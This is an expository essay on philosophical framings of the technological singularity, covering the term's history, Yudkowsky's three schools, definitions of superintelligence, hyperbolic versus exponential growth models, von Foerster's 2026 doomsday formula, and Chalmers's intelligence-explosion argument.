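# The technological singularity as a transhuman stage of progress: how philosophers have framed it

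## What "singularity", "transhuman" and "superintelligence" mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period when technical progress transforms human life so deeply that older expectations no longer apply. Most versions tie this transformation to superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds any person or large group of people at almost all intellectual tasks. That mind might be a machine, a network of machines and people, or a descendant of present humans. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea of the singularity between the 1950s and the 1990s, and philosophers have argued over it since.

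*Sustainable Development, Technological Singularity and Ethics* (Mantatov and Tutubalin, 2018) describes the singularity as a "transhuman" stage of scientific and technical progress, at which superintelligence "will be practically implemented". Mantatov and Tutubalin, philosophers in Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia, combine Marxist materialism with the Russian tradition of cosmism. Nearly every term in their description is disputed. "Stage" implies a period, whereas other writers expect a single event. "Transhuman" implies that humans will advance too, whereas others expect machines to leave them behind. Published definitions of superintelligence range from one that a chess program meets to one that only a mind surpassing whole research fields would meet. "Progress" does not specify what is growing or what curve the growth follows.

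### How the word came into use

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often present the sentence as von Neumann's own words, as Mantatov and Tutubalin do, taking it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation. It does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

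The metaphor may come from either astronomy or mathematics. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to black holes, whose event horizon hides everything inside from an outside observer. That fits Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, and who in a 1983 magazine piece compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. It fits Ulam less well, because his phrase "essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A function cannot be analytically continued to an essential singularity. Ulam does not spell out the connection and may not have intended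 one, but for 1958 the mathematical reading seems at least as good as the astronomical one.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and did not use the word "singularity" for it.

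Vinge (1993) combined the two strands in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoting both Ulam and Good. Vinge noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, and held that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity. Without it, Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intellect: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) then introduced the term to a mass readership, supporting it with a theory of evolution and giving a date of 2045.

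### Three meanings that people run together

By the 2000s, "singularity" had so many meanings that several writers tried to classify them. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three theses, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

Accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, is the mildest sense of "singularity". On this view, technology helps produce more technology, so the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did, and more than people expect. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive.

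Vinge's event horizon thesis is about predicting the future. Vinge argues that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can foresee that future at all, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played chess as well as Deep Blue.

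The intelligence explosion is Good's thesis. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a first improvement would lead to about ten in all before the process died out, whereas at 1.1 the process would keep growing until physics or something else stopped it.

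The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the event horizon thesis, that such predictions are impossible, and the explosion thesis, that progress would outpace the old trend once faster minds were doing the research. So evidence for one thesis cannot simply count as evidence for "the singularity". A long, smooth price curve for chips supports Kurzweil's thesis but not the claim that the future is unknowable.

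Mantatov and Tutubalin show how easily the meanings merge. Their opening definition describes progress becoming "so fast and complex that it will be unpredictable", which combines acceleration with the event horizon. The next sentence adds superintelligence, self-reproducing machines and the integration of humans with their technology. They also recognize that it is awkward to forecast a state that is unpredictable by definition.

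Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, with Yudkowsky's three as the main groupings. Some of the others are nearly opposites of these. One defines the singularity as the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, as at the middle of an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky had already objected that this definition only identifies when the moment occurs and gives no reason to care about it.

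*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues, sets out a more orderly test. A singularity hypothesis must have three components: a named quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad adopts this test in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Eden later listed superintelligence as a separate component, explaining that the earlier definition had left it implicit.

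Authors who sound alike differ on what is accelerating and whether it leads to a break with the past. For Good, the quantity is intelligence, and for Kurzweil it is computations per second per dollar. The physicist Eric Chaisson measures the energy that flows through a gram of matter each second, in galaxies as well as in animals and aeroplanes. Eden notes that Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones. Mantatov and Tutubalin describe a clear break, in which present social institutions are unlikely to survive, but their quantity, "scientific and technical progress", is vague because it has no unit.

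Whether progress looks like a "singularity" can depend on which quantity is measured. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute, which multiplies together the gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then compute grows exponentially while ability grows linearly, by one step a year.

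### Transhuman and posthuman

The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the term "transhumanism" with a 1957 essay of that title. He thought the human species could transcend itself, "in its entirety, as humanity", through science and deliberate effort, while remaining human. Later writers turned this idea into a sequence from human to transhuman to posthuman. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, described people who adopt new technologies and ways of life as "transhuman" because they are in transition to something else. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim at a posthuman condition.

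A transhuman, then, is beyond present human limits but continuous with humanity, as a person with a greatly improved memory and a lifespan of two centuries would be. A posthuman is so far beyond present humans that it no longer counts as one of them. No sharp line divides the two, and a gradual series of enhancements could lead from one to the other without any step at which humanity visibly stopped. (Critical posthumanism is a different thing altogether: a school in the humanities that rejects the idea of man as the separate, sovereign centre of things, and is often hostile to transhumanism.)

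Some writers on AI use "transhuman" for anything smarter than people, whether or not it has human ancestry, as in Vinge's "transhuman devices" and Yudkowsky's "transhuman mind". A "transhuman stage" could therefore mean a time of enhanced humans or a time when machines have overtaken them. Eden regards these as two singularities under one name, the first usually described as a utopia and the second often as a catastrophe, and blames much of the confusion in public debate on the shared name. Mantatov and Tutubalin want both at once, with a machine superintelligence that is humanity's ally and expands what humans can do. Their view includes a prediction about how the two would relate, which needs support beyond the word "transhuman".

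### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This requires breadth, so it excludes chess programs. Mantatov and Tutubalin use the term more loosely, with two meanings. One is machine intelligence that beats humans at certain skills and operations, which many programs have done for decades. The other is the capacity for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. A system might have one without the other. It might excel at everything except AI research, or it might start with modest abilities and steadily improve its successors.

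Bostrom does not specify how much "greatly" is or which humans are the comparison. Genewein and colleagues specify both. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem. The system must do this across virtually all domains of human activity, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to match or beat 200,000 person-years of skilled work within a year. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a less capable system, one at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

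The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because humans get more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human ability would otherwise keep rising. Without this limit, the experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and then no machine could ever beat them. Some AI results from 2026 may already meet this standard on individual problems, but meeting it across the breadth the definition demands is much harder. Among these results, the same report lists a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

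This definition covers what a superintelligence can do, but not what kind of mind it has. Vinge thought the kind mattered. In his terms, a human-like mind running a million times faster would be only "weakly" superhuman, and a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a single human insight. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a large enough group of fast, expert-level copies could meet their definition. It is doubtful that Vinge's event horizon would apply to such a group, because its individual thoughts might be intelligible to us, though far too numerous to follow.

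### Why only one curve has a singularity

Suppose a quantity I starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it gains in proportion to its size (dI/dt = 0.1 × I), so its percentage growth rate stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, its percentage growth rate rises with I (dI/dt = 0.1 × I²).

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
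|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The three would be hard to tell apart after two years if the measurements were slightly noisy, but after ten years one of them no longer has a numerical value.

The algebra is short. Start from dI/dt = kI², and write I₀ for the value at time zero. Divide by I² and integrate both sides:

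−1/I = kt + C

At time zero this gives C = −1/I₀. Substitute and rearrange:

I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

I goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kI₀), where the denominator reaches zero. With k = 0.1 and I₀ = 1, this happens at year 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. An exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate doubles every 6.9 years. It grows without limit, but its value is finite on every date, so it has no singularity.

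In Sandberg's general form, growth is proportional to I raised to a power φ. I grows exponentially when φ = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when φ is even slightly above 1. A φ closer to 1 delays that date. In the example above, φ = 1.1 moves it from year 10 to year 100.

Most talk of the singularity is about curves that have no singularity in the strict mathematical sense. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and also described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, so the two remarks are consistent only if the word refers more loosely to accelerating change. Genewein and colleagues concede that people now use it for any rapid take-off in AI. Superintelligence does not require acceleration. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, machine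 ability rises in a straight line from far below the human level, attracts little notice, and then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising.

Hardly anyone believes that growth would actually become infinite. Some economists therefore reject any growth model that contains an infinity, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg finds this too hasty, since a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end, when factors it leaves out become dominant. The economist Michael Kremer's model of population is an example. It assumes that technology improves in proportion to both the number of people and the technology they already have, and that population rises to whatever number the technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make the yearly increase in population proportional to the square of the population, which is the equation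 solved above. Actual population growth departed from this hyperbolic path in the 1970s, as people began to have fewer children and invest more in each.

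## The singularity as the next stage of evolution

Kremer's model describes only human population. Other writers hold that the same kind of acceleration has occurred throughout the history of life, from the first cells to computer chips, and that the singularity is the next step. On this view, anyone who expects the changes to stop with humans should explain why, while the singularity needs no special explanation, because life has already changed its basic machinery several times at ever shorter intervals.

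### Adams and Moravec

The American historian Henry Adams made an early calculation of this kind. World coal output had doubled roughly every ten years for much of the nineteenth century. In 1904, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, Adams generalized from coal to a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He extended the law to thought in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He argued that history passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 (√300) and the final "ethereal" phase about 4 (√17), so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the same calculation gave 2025.

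Taking square roots gives different results in different units. Measured in centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, and the square root of 3 is about 1.73, which makes the next phase 173 years long rather than 17. But later writers kept the same pattern of argument. They took a series of historical stages, showed that the stages get shorter, and found the date at which their length reaches zero.

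In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described machines as the next stage of evolution. He started from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, and that DNA began as their by-product and then took over. Moravec thought a second takeover was under way. Culture already passes from mind to mind without genes, and he expected that it would no longer need human bodies either once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves. The machines would be our descendants, though not our biological ones. Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the brain's power at ten trillion calculations a second. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict a supercomputer with human power by 2010 and a personal computer with the same power by 2030. Hardware passed both marks early, but no human-level mind came with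 it, and the price trend he used to date the hardware doesn't show what else a mind requires.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's theory, a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then runs into its limits, so its progress traces an S-shaped curve. As it levels off, pressure builds to find a replacement, which starts its own S-curve from a higher point. In computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, and tubes to transistors and then integrated circuits. Each technology reached its limits, but the price of a calculation kept falling. Kurzweil calls this pattern "a cascade of S-curves" and holds that the cascade as a whole is exponential.

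It is exponential, on this theory, because engineers use the best tools of one generation to design the next. Kurzweil put this into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Power depends on knowledge, and new knowledge depends on power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

That is ordinary exponential growth. Success also attracts money, so suppose that spending on computing grows exponentially too, as e^(ct), and speeds up learning in proportion. Then

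dW/dt = ab × e^(ct) × W, which gives W(t) = W₀ × exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

Kurzweil's model describes exponential growth whose exponent also grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the value is finite on every date, so the model contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil must therefore have another basis for his date for the singularity.

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a comparison between computers and human brains. He put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and ten billion brains at 10²⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he projected from the trend in computing that $1,000 would buy the power of one brain by around 2020 and of all ten billion by the mid-2040s. Spending a trillion dollars a year on such machines would then add a billion times the computing power of the whole human race every year. Kurzweil judged that a change of that size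 would be "profound and disruptive" enough to be called the singularity. His other famous date is 2029, when he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person.

The law would be a theory about the computer industry if Kurzweil had stopped there. He extends it to the whole history of the universe, in six epochs. In the first, physics and chemistry, the only patterns are those of atoms and molecules. In the second, DNA records the designs of living things. Brains, in the third, store patterns that an animal learns within its own life, and in the fourth, people build technology. Each epoch uses what the previous one produced, and each takes less time. The fifth epoch is the singularity, when human intelligence merges with its technology. Kurzweil expects this to happen piecemeal, through implants and tiny robots in the bloodstream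 that add artificial thinking to the biological kind until the artificial part does most of the work. (Whether the original person survives is a separate question.)

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy into computronium, matter that computes about as efficiently as physics allows. He thinks a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from its first machines to this stage. Since astronomers see no sign of another civilization doing this, he concludes that humans are probably the first.

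In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the law and both dates, as Sarosiek (2025) reports in the review essay *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*. The 2029 forecast is now for AI that matches people in every intellectual field. The expected route to machine intelligence has changed. In 2005, Kurzweil thought the best route was to scan the brain and copy its workings. In 2024, he answers an imaginary sceptic called Cassandra, who asks about "a neural net with sufficient processing power" and doesn't mention brain scanning. Kurzweil also promises that diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, when medicine will add at least a year to their remaining life for each year that passes. Sarosiek complains that Kurzweil never properly explains why many of his earlier predictions missed their dates. The complaint is fair, though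 the 2029 forecast looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005.

### Two lists of milestones and nearly one equation

Kurzweil's most ambitious evidence is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next one, and these gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Writers in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one story, have since studied such lists more carefully than Kurzweil did.

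In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev (2025), of HSE University in Moscow, compared two of these lists. Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva, compiled the one that Kurzweil used for a version of the chart. Its 27 milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago to the internet, and include the first flowering plants, the taming of fire and the steam engine. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled the other, which has 20 events from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. People often call it the Snooks–Panov series because the Australian economist Graeme Snooks described a similar acceleration, though according to Korotayev he did not try to calculate a date from it.

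Korotayev divided one year by the gap to the next event, which gives a rate y in milestones per year. He then looked for the curve, and the date of infinity, that best fitted each list:

Modis: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Panov: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Both exponents are so close to 1 that the rate is roughly 2 divided by the number of years left. Two thousand years before the end date, milestones come about once a millennium, and 200 years before it, about once a century. Each milestone therefore arrives about halfway through the time remaining. On Modis's list, the Industrial Revolution falls in 1775, when 254 years were left, and the next milestone, which groups modern physics with electricity and the car, comes 125 years later. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in each list, while an exponential fitted to Modis's data accounts for 28%. So the data Kurzweil borrowed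 contradict his description of them, because they follow a curve with a true singularity, which his own model lacks.

Korotayev was most impressed that Modis and Panov had compiled their lists independently. Neither knew of the other's work, and their bibliographies share no sources. The lists barely correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet the two curves are almost the same.

Korotayev takes the date of around 2027 as a sign that the old pattern must end at about that time, not that progress will become infinite, and he thinks the end has already begun. He treats the singularity as an inflection point where acceleration gives way to slowdown, and traces it back to 1973, when population and the world economy both stopped growing hyperbolically. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, the Moscow scholar Nazaretyan takes the same kind of series to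 mean that history will reach a decisive fork near the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that the calculations do not give that date. Panov assumed that each interval is shorter than the last by a constant factor, found the factor to be 2.67, and arrived at 2004, according to the slides of Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. Panov then turned to studying the slowdown of science and technology.

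### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

One forecast of this type has now reached its predicted date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a short paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958.

A population of N individuals grows by aN a year, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as N rises, because the flies compete for food, and the population levels off in an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people then means better technology and faster growth. Let a rise with N, as a = a₀N^(1/k). Then

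dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

With k = 1 this is the hyperbolic equation already solved, and the same steps for any k give N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite and K stands for the constants. The best fit to the 24 estimates was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The stated margin was five and a half years either way.

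The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates and projections, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when the curve failed. Korotayev says the early 1970s, whereas the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it was still fairly accurate until about 1993. Both are right, because Korotayev is talking about the growth rate and MacEachern about the number of people. In 1975 the formula predicted growth of 1.9% a year, which was close to the actual rate. By 1990 it predicted 2.7%, but actual growth had fallen to about 1.7%. Population had risen above the curve in the 1960s, however, and the curve did not catch up until the early 1990s.

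The cause was a fall in the global birth rate, largely because families chose to have fewer children. The rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect infinitely many people. They had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half.

A formula that had fit nearly two thousand years of data thus stopped working within about fifteen years of its publication. It described a feedback between population and technology, not a law of nature, and that feedback ended when richer and healthier people stopped having larger families. Any curve in this section could fail in the same way, and a close fit to past data would not reveal this in advance.

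### Milestones chosen by hindsight

People know far more about the last century than about the Jurassic, and more of it seems important to them. Lists of history's great turning points therefore tend to include more events per year as they near the present. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with each one half as far from the present as the one before, for example, Korotayev's equation follows automatically, and the date at which it reaches infinity falls close to the end of the list.

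The dates are consistent with this objection. Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921. Panov presented his result in 2003 and got 2004. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko published a calculation in 2001 and got 1981. The near-perfect fit does little to pin the date down, because most of the points have no bearing on it. Moving the end from 2004 to 2027 changes the distance to the last dinosaurs by less than one part in a million. Only the most recent few events matter, and those are the hardest to judge in hindsight. After 35 years, for example, it is hard to say whether the collapse of the communist bloc ranks with the first stone tools.

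Korotayev shares some of these doubts and has criticized how both Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. But he replies that two people with no sources in common would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Kurzweil had argued similarly, plotting fifteen lists by different compilers that fall along roughly the same line. However, compilers who used different sources might still all tend to include too many recent events.

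A better reply is to use data that nobody has to select, such as population or energy flow. With population, the predicted date does not move forward with the date of the observer. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have placed doomsday within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. For energy, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) gives figures in ergs per second per gram. Stars and galaxies range from about 0.01 to 100, and plants and animals from 1,000 to 100,000. Hunter-gatherer societies reach about 40,000, farming societies 100,000, and today's developed countries 2 million. These figures support the claim that complexity has been rising for a very long time, and faster recently. They do not give a date for a singularity, and Chaisson describes the recent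 growth in human energy use as exponential, which would not produce one.

### S-curves that look like explosions

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil borrowed, rejects what Kurzweil made of them. In Modis's view nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long, and real growth is logistic:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

where M is a ceiling. When N is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of what an exponential would give, and with noisy data nobody could tell the two apart. At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, and from then on each year adds less than the year before. Kurzweil speaks of a "knee" in the curve, where growth seems to take off. If the curve is really logistic, Modis estimates, the quantity will rise only about a hundredfold more after that point. Modis reads his own milestones as an S-curve with its steepest part around the year 2000.

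Kurzweil can reply that his theory already assumes that each individual technology follows an S-curve. His argument then depends on another curve always beginning, as has happened so far in computing. He expected ordinary chips to stop shrinking by about 2020 and carbon nanotubes to take over. Graphics processors took over instead, and they supply the latest points on updated versions of his chart.

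Population had no such successor, since nothing else began producing more people when births fell. But something else may begin producing more researchers, whose growing numbers drove technology in von Foerster's feedback. Alexander (2019), in the essay *1960*, argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity that the old trend was heading for, and that AI might revive it by letting money buy research directly, without waiting for children to grow up. If it did, Korotayev's slowdown would be temporary. A slowdown also need not mean that little is left to discover. The Big History writer David LePoire, who also expects a slowdown, points out that half of the discoveries are still to come at the midpoint of an S-curve.

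### From a trend to a purpose

Kurzweil calls the growth of order the "purpose" of technological change, and the singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini argue that this is how he turns a likely outcome into an inevitable one. A trend can stop, but a purpose built into the universe is harder to stop, so an interruption such as the fall in births becomes a detour. Sarosiek similarly argues that the law has become "a secular teleology of progress" in which technology takes the place of evolution. Sarosiek adds that evolution was never a competition for speed. Organisms interpret their surroundings because their surroundings can hurt them, and faster processing does not by itself produce a being to which the results matter.

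There is little support in biology for the idea that evolution has a purpose. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its present surroundings, which is often something simple. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began about as simple as it could be, so random change was bound to make a few lineages more complex, while bacteria remained the most successful organisms on Earth. The most complex organisms can therefore become more complex over time even if life as a whole has no direction.

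The evolutionary view can survive without a purpose, although Teilhard de Chardin and the Russian cosmists, who came before Kurzweil, would not have wanted it to. Chaisson calls evolution "unceasing, uncaring, and unpredictable" and is sceptical of forecasts, yet thinks it inevitable that new forms of complexity will emerge, and that some may supplant humanity. This view keeps the continuity with the past but offers no date for the next stage and no assurance that people will be part of it. Bostrom is cautious in another way. According to Fisher and Severini, he thinks humanity will probably reach a posthuman condition if present trends in technology continue and if superintelligence is feasible. Kurzweil's long curves are relevant to the first condition, but the age of a trend does not help to show whether superintelligence is feasible, which is a question about minds and machines.

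## The singularity as the conclusion of an argument about machines

Analytic philosophers approach the singularity without any theory of history. They ask whether superintelligence follows from premises about minds and machines. If it does, and the premises are true, the conclusion holds even if Kurzweil chose his milestones badly and computing stops getting cheaper. However, such an argument gives very little indication of when superintelligence would arrive.

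### From Good to Chalmers

Spelled out, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. So it can design a machine better than itself.
3. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so machine intelligence will rise far beyond the human level.

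Good left out the second step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied it and then rebuilt the whole argument because the third step needs more support. Each machine might improve on the last by less and less, and a machine that can design a successor might not do so.

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, set out the argument with three explicit premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. The extension premise is that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and the amplification premise is that AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

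The time frames are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. When he raised the possibility of a ban at the West Point military academy, the consensus there was that the US government would not attempt one, because it would only make a foreign power more likely to create such systems first.

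The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York. In a scathing post published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he complained that the qualification reduces the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". That isn't quite fair to the written version, where a defeater can only block the use of an ability. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, the argument would be wrong. But Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is blurry. If progress stopped because energy or money ran out, one could call that a defeater or conclude that the ability was never there. Calling it a defeater protects the argument from a failed prediction.

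### Extendible methods

Chalmers has two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, and something that behaves roughly like a person would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead to some extent, should be able to do it much faster.

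The evolutionary argument is the weaker one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that it evolves easily. They thought that other evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, could partly answer this objection, but Chalmers later gave the argument a secondary role.

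Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve and the improved version yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't clearly extendible, since having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy behaves like the original, a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, which is how today's AI systems have improved.

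The premise has to be extended only slightly, from the level of an average person to just above that of the best. An opponent would have to accept quite a coincidence, either that humans are at a peak of intelligence or that human engineers can build machines up to exactly the human level and no further.

### The proportionality thesis

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many steps, and Chalmers needs a reason to think the steps won't get smaller. He assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this a proportionality thesis.

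Suppose that human intelligence scores 100 and the best machine humans can design scores 110, or 10% more. By the thesis, the best machine that this one can design is 10% better than the best humans can design, so it scores 121. The next scores 133, and after 49 generations the score is more than a hundred times the human one. Now suppose instead that the gains halve, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer, so Good's reasoning seems to hold at each step, but the total gain never exceeds 22%, however many generations follow. Only the first case leads to superintelligence, and the two cases differ only in whether the thesis holds.

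In support, Chalmers notes that small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing like it. This is suggestive, but it compares two people at one time. It doesn't show that a tenth generation of machines could design the eleventh as easily as the first was designed, and this is where Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions.

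The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered 26 of them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as at least a fixed size, so the series can't converge. This answers the logical objection, but one can still doubt that steps of that size will continue. Chalmers conceded that his conclusion may depend largely on whether they do, and regretted that no commentator had concentrated on this question. One commentator did raise it. According to Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

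A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument. Define a "superteacher" as one who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a pupil's brain can only absorb so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so Good's must be convincing because of some fact about machines, such as that their designers can enlarge them.

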